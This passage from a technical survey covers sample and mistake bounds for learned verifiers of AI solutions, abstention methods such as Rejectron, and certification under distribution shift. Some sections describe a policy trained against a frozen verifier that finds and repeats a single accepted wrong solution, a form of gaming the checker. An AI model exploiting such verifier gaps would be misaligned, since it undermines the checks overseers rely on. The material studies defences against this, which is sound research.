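For a million candidate verifiers, 5% error and a 1% chance of failure, this is 20 × (13.82 + 4.61) = 368.4, so 369 problems are enough. The same formula applies to simple verifiers, except that m counts labelled solutions instead of problems. The trustable verifier's stronger guarantee comes from having far more examples per problem. At 200,000 negative examples per problem, 369 problems supply about 74 million negative examples.

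### Problems with many correct proofs

Most problems have more correct proofs than anyone could list. Suppose the training data contain only one random correct proof of each problem and no wrong solutions. Balcan and colleagues propose keeping every verifier in the class that accepts all of these proofs, and accepting a new solution only if all the remaining verifiers accept it. The true verifier is always among them, so this rule never accepts a wrong solution to any problem.

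It can reject correct solutions, however. For it to accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct proofs on all but a share ε of problems, a sufficient number of training problems is

m = (|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (η · ε)

The number of problems required grows with |H| instead of its logarithm. The remaining verifiers may each reject different correct proofs, so the derivation has to cover all 2^|H| possible sets of remaining verifiers. For a million candidate verifiers, with η and ε both 5% and δ still 1%, the formula gives about 2.8 × 10⁸ problems.

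No algorithm can avoid this linear growth for every class. Balcan and colleagues describe a single problem whose possible solutions fall into |H| groups, where all the solutions in one group are wrong and all the others are correct. Each verifier rejects a different group, so seeing a correct proof rules out only the verifier that rejects its group. With a million verifiers and 250,000 proofs, any learner that accepts at least half of the correct solutions still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a wrong one.

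Other classes need much less data. In another of the paper's examples, a solution is correct if it uses only valid axioms, but the learner doesn't know which axioms are valid. With 20 possible axioms, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, verifiers. The learner can allow each axiom once it has appeared in a correct proof. Any valid axiom still missing after many proofs must be rare, so rejecting proofs that use it does little harm. A union bound over the 20 axioms shows that about 61,000 proofs are enough for the same guarantee that needed 280 million before.

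### What a neural verifier would need

The guarantee for trustable verifiers requires a finite set of steps that a program can list. In ordinary language, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token steps. That makes it infeasible to generate the negative examples, even though the number of training problems grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible steps. If each token counts as a step, a 500-token proof has 25 million negative examples, which is feasible, but any rewording of the proof then counts as wrong unless the gold-standard reasoner also produced it.

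Under the gold standard, a trustable verifier has to reject even valid proofs that the reasoner didn't produce, and valid steps that don't lead to a solution. If each problem has a single gold-standard proof, one can write that proof by trying every possible step until the verifier accepts one, then moving on to the next. In the 20-step example, this takes at most 200,000 calls. Balcan and colleagues point out that learning to verify in this strict sense is therefore equivalent to learning to generate the proof, as long as the set of possible steps is small.

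The class must also contain the true verifier. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) verifiers, for which the formula gives a requirement of about 220 billion problems. The formula is more useful for choosing among a fixed list of trained models or prompts. With 1,000 candidates, it requires only 231 problems, but one of the candidates would have to be perfect.

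If none of the candidates is perfect, the learner can choose the one that fails on the fewest training problems. With a million candidates, this takes about 15,300 problems, and the guarantee is only that the chosen verifier's failure rate is within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's. If the best fails on 10% of problems, the chosen one could fail on 15%. A failure can mean that the verifier accepts just one wrong solution out of billions, but a policy that keeps retrying may find that solution.

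Finally, the problems must keep coming from the same distribution. If users start asking harder questions, the verifier may fail on a larger share of them.

A team could instead use the idea to test a verifier trained in some other way. The test would need 300 fresh problems, each with a complete list of acceptable proofs. If the verifier accepts every listed proof and rejects every one-step deviation, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 1.0% of problems, whichever policy writes the solutions. This doesn't require a finite class or a perfect verifier. At 200,000 deviations per problem, the test would take about 60 million verifier calls. It would suit puzzles, or algebra with a fixed list of legal moves. Balcan and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody seems to have published such a test on a neural verifier.

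### Bounding mistakes on any sequence of solutions

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, make no assumption about the distribution of problems or solutions. Their verifier learns *online*: in each round it receives a problem and a solution, and either accepts the solution or identifies the first faulty step. A trusted judge then gives the correct verdict, and the verifier updates itself if it was wrong. The policy may choose each solution after seeing all the earlier verdicts, so the theory covers solutions written in response to the verifier. The theory bounds the total number of mistakes the verifier makes, however long the sequence.

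A false acceptance here means missing the first faulty step, and a false rejection means rejecting a valid step. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have agreed with the judge so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so with a million candidates the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes, though all of them could be false acceptances.

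To avoid all false acceptances, the verifier has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate does. Each false rejection may then eliminate only one candidate, so there could be 999,999 false rejections. *Verify to Amplify* works out the trade-off between these extremes by capping the number of false acceptances. The table gives upper limits for any class of a million verifiers that includes the true one.

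| False acceptances allowed | Limit on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing even one false acceptance can make a large difference. In the extreme case, each verifier in the class rejects exactly one solution. A learner that accepts everything then makes only one mistake, which identifies the true verifier. In the example with 20 axioms, however, the learner needs no false acceptances. Each false rejection reveals at least one new valid axiom, so the learner makes at most 20 false rejections.

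For some infinite classes, a verifier whose budget of false acceptances is even slightly too small has no limit on its total mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* describes a class based on 10-dimensional vectors for which a verifier with a budget of 8 can keep making mistakes forever, while one with a budget of 9 makes at most 9 in total.

These limits cap the number of mistakes the verifier makes, but not the number of labels the judge must provide. The judge has to check every verdict because the verifier can't identify which ones are wrong. If the 42 mistakes allowed by a budget of 4 are spread over a million solutions, the judge has to check all million to be sure of correcting every mistake.

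### Making a weak policy reliable

A team will usually want to stop consulting the judge at some point and freeze the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* gives a guarantee for a frozen verifier that helps a fixed policy write solutions.

Suppose that whenever the steps so far are correct, the policy has at least a 20% chance of writing a correct next step. A ten-step solution could have as little as a one-in-ten-million chance of being entirely correct. But the policy can propose one step at a time and try again whenever the verifier rejects a step. With a perfect verifier and up to 35 attempts per step, it would finish a correct solution at least about 99.6% of the time and average at most five attempts per step. If it runs out of attempts, the system answers "I don't know".

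A correct step here must make progress as well as be logically valid, because a valid step can lead to a dead end from which no correct next step exists. The judge therefore has to check for both. The policy may also be a group of models with different strengths, as long as, at each step, at least one of them has a 20% chance of producing a correct step.

To train the verifier, the team runs this process on random problems with the judge checking the verdicts. Each mistake produces a new version of the verifier. The team then tests the versions on a second set of problems and keeps one that does well. Let M_a and M_r be the limits on false acceptances and false rejections, and let ε be the total error the team will tolerate. With high probability, the finished system gives a wrong solution to at most a share

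ε · M_a / (M_a + M_r)

of new problems. It answers "I don't know" on at most a share ε of problems, plus a small allowance for bad luck and the share of problems on which the policy is too weak.

For a million candidates and one allowed false acceptance, M_a is 1 and M_r is at most 1,413. With ε = 5%, the system is wrong on at most 0.0035% of problems, and the first training set needs about 226,000 problems. The majority rule needs about 6,100, but its guarantee allows wrong solutions to 2.5% of problems. Reducing that to 0.0035% would take about 4.3 million problems, so the cautious verifier needs far fewer training problems when wrong solutions do enough harm to require such a low error rate.

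The guarantee holds even if the policy reacts to the verifier's verdicts while it works on a problem. It doesn't cover a different policy, including one later trained against the frozen verifier. Extending the guarantee to that policy requires a new round of training with the judge.

The verifier also has to learn from its own interactions with the policy. *Verify to Amplify* proves that a seemingly simpler method, training it on recordings of the policy working with the judge, can be much worse. In the paper's example, once a verifier has wrongly rejected a correct step, the policy proposes one particular wrong step about half the time. The judge never rejects correct steps, so this wrong step almost never appears in the recordings. With m recordings and a class of VC dimension d, the resulting verifier must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of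 order d/m. Interactive training reduces the second rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy in this example is artificial, but a real model could plausibly also behave differently after a rejection.

If each problem has a short, complete list of correct solutions, a program can replace the human judge and answer the verifier's queries by checking the list.

The theory still assumes that the class contains the true verifier and that the judge is always right. The paper reports no experiments, and it lists noisy feedback and efficiently computing the best verdict under a budget as open problems. In practice, a team could imitate the method by regularly fine-tuning a neural verifier on judged transcripts of its own interactions, with a larger penalty for false acceptances, but the mistake limits wouldn't apply. The joint training by Li, Shan and colleagues also updates a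 verifier as its policy changes, but it uses no reference answers and so has no trusted judge.

### Abstaining on suspicious solutions

Another way to handle arbitrary solutions is to let the verifier abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any new distribution and assumes only that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the hypothesis class. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorems for uncovered outputs, because those theorems apply to verifiers that must give a verdict on every output.

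Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, uses labelled outputs from the old policy and unlabelled outputs from the new one:

1. Train a verifier h that fits all the old labels.
2. Among the verifiers that agree with h on every old output, find the one that disagrees with it on the most new outputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new outputs, abstain wherever they disagree, and repeat step 2 on the outputs that remain. Otherwise stop.

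Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the new outputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. The true rule agrees with h on all the old outputs, so it is always among the verifiers considered in step 2. When the algorithm stops, none of these verifiers disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new outputs. Since the true rule is one of them, h is wrong on at most that fraction.

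In the five-kinds example, suppose h judges kinds A to D correctly. A verifier that differs from h only on kind E, the new technique, agrees with h on every old output and disagrees on 5% of the new ones. This exceeds ε = 2%, so Rejectron abstains on kind E.

The algorithm can also catch a mistake that was rare until training against the verifier made it common. If the old outputs contain no example of the mistake, step 2 can find a verifier that reverses h's verdict only on outputs with that mistake. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h chooses the new outputs, so it covers a policy trained against h. If the policy then trains against the abstaining verifier, the team has to run the algorithm again on fresh outputs.

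The unlabelled new outputs are essential because, if the team fixed the abstention rule before seeing them, a policy that found a single accepted mistake could repeat it forever. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) ("OOD" means out-of-distribution) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that unlabelled examples are necessary, and with the first abstention guarantees for arbitrary classes of bounded VC dimension. A team that can sample from its new policy can easily get these examples.

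The amount of data is a bigger problem. With n labelled old outputs, n unlabelled new ones and a class of VC dimension d, let

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier is wrong on at most 2ε* of the new policy's outputs and abstains on at most ε* of the *old* policy's outputs. For a linear verifier on a representation with 2,048 numbers, reaching ε* = 5% takes about 127 million outputs of each type. Even with d = 10, it takes about 440,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes.

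The limit on abstentions is also weak for the new policy. It is ε* plus the total variation between the policies, which is about 0.97 after 10 nats of drift, so the verifier could abstain on every new output without violating the guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of outputs, no algorithm can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

The search in step 2 is easy to approximate with a neural network. The team trains a second copy of the verifier to repeat h's verdicts on the old outputs and reverse them on the new ones, with much more weight on the old outputs. But a large model could learn to recognise the new policy's style, such as boxed final answers, and reverse every verdict on solutions in that style. Rejectron would then abstain on all of them, even if h judges them correctly. A small trained layer on a fixed representation is less able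 to do this, but also less likely to be able to represent the true rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one experiment they found letters that a trained classifier got wrong and repeated them many times in the test set. In another they trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that doesn't use the labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and it rejected mostly the repeated errors and the capitals. No one appears to have published trials of the idea on verifiers of language-model solutions.

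### Certifying low error or reporting a shift

*Testable learning with distribution shift*, a framework from Klivans and co-authors, gives one answer for the whole new policy instead of abstaining on individual solutions. The algorithm again receives labelled old outputs and unlabelled new ones. It either certifies that its verifier has low error on the new policy or reports a shift. If the two distributions are the same, it must certify with high probability. If they differ, it may do either, but any certificate must be correct with high probability.

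A team could build such a test from an abstaining verifier. Suppose ε* is 5%. If the policy hasn't changed, the verifier abstains on at most 5% of the policy's outputs, so the team could report a shift whenever it abstains on more than 6%. If it abstains on 6% or less, at most 10% of the verdicts are wrong, so the error is at most 16% even if every abstention counts as a mistake, apart from sampling error in the abstention rate. The test needs as much data as Rejectron and shares its sensitivity to harmless changes of style, which it would report as shifts.

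The framework's known efficient algorithms avoid Rejectron's search, but they cover simple classes such as linear classifiers and typically assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. There is no reason to expect a neural network's representations of solutions to follow such a distribution, so the proofs don't apply to a neural verifier. No one seems to have published an attempt to apply the framework to a neural verifier.

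A team that can label 300 of the new policy's outputs will learn more from those labels than from any of these certificates, because a direct test doesn't assume that the class contains a perfect verifier. Certificates and abstention are more useful where labels are slow or impossible to get. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an online platform that can label public messages to train a classifier but will also use the classifier on private messages, which it can't label for privacy reasons.
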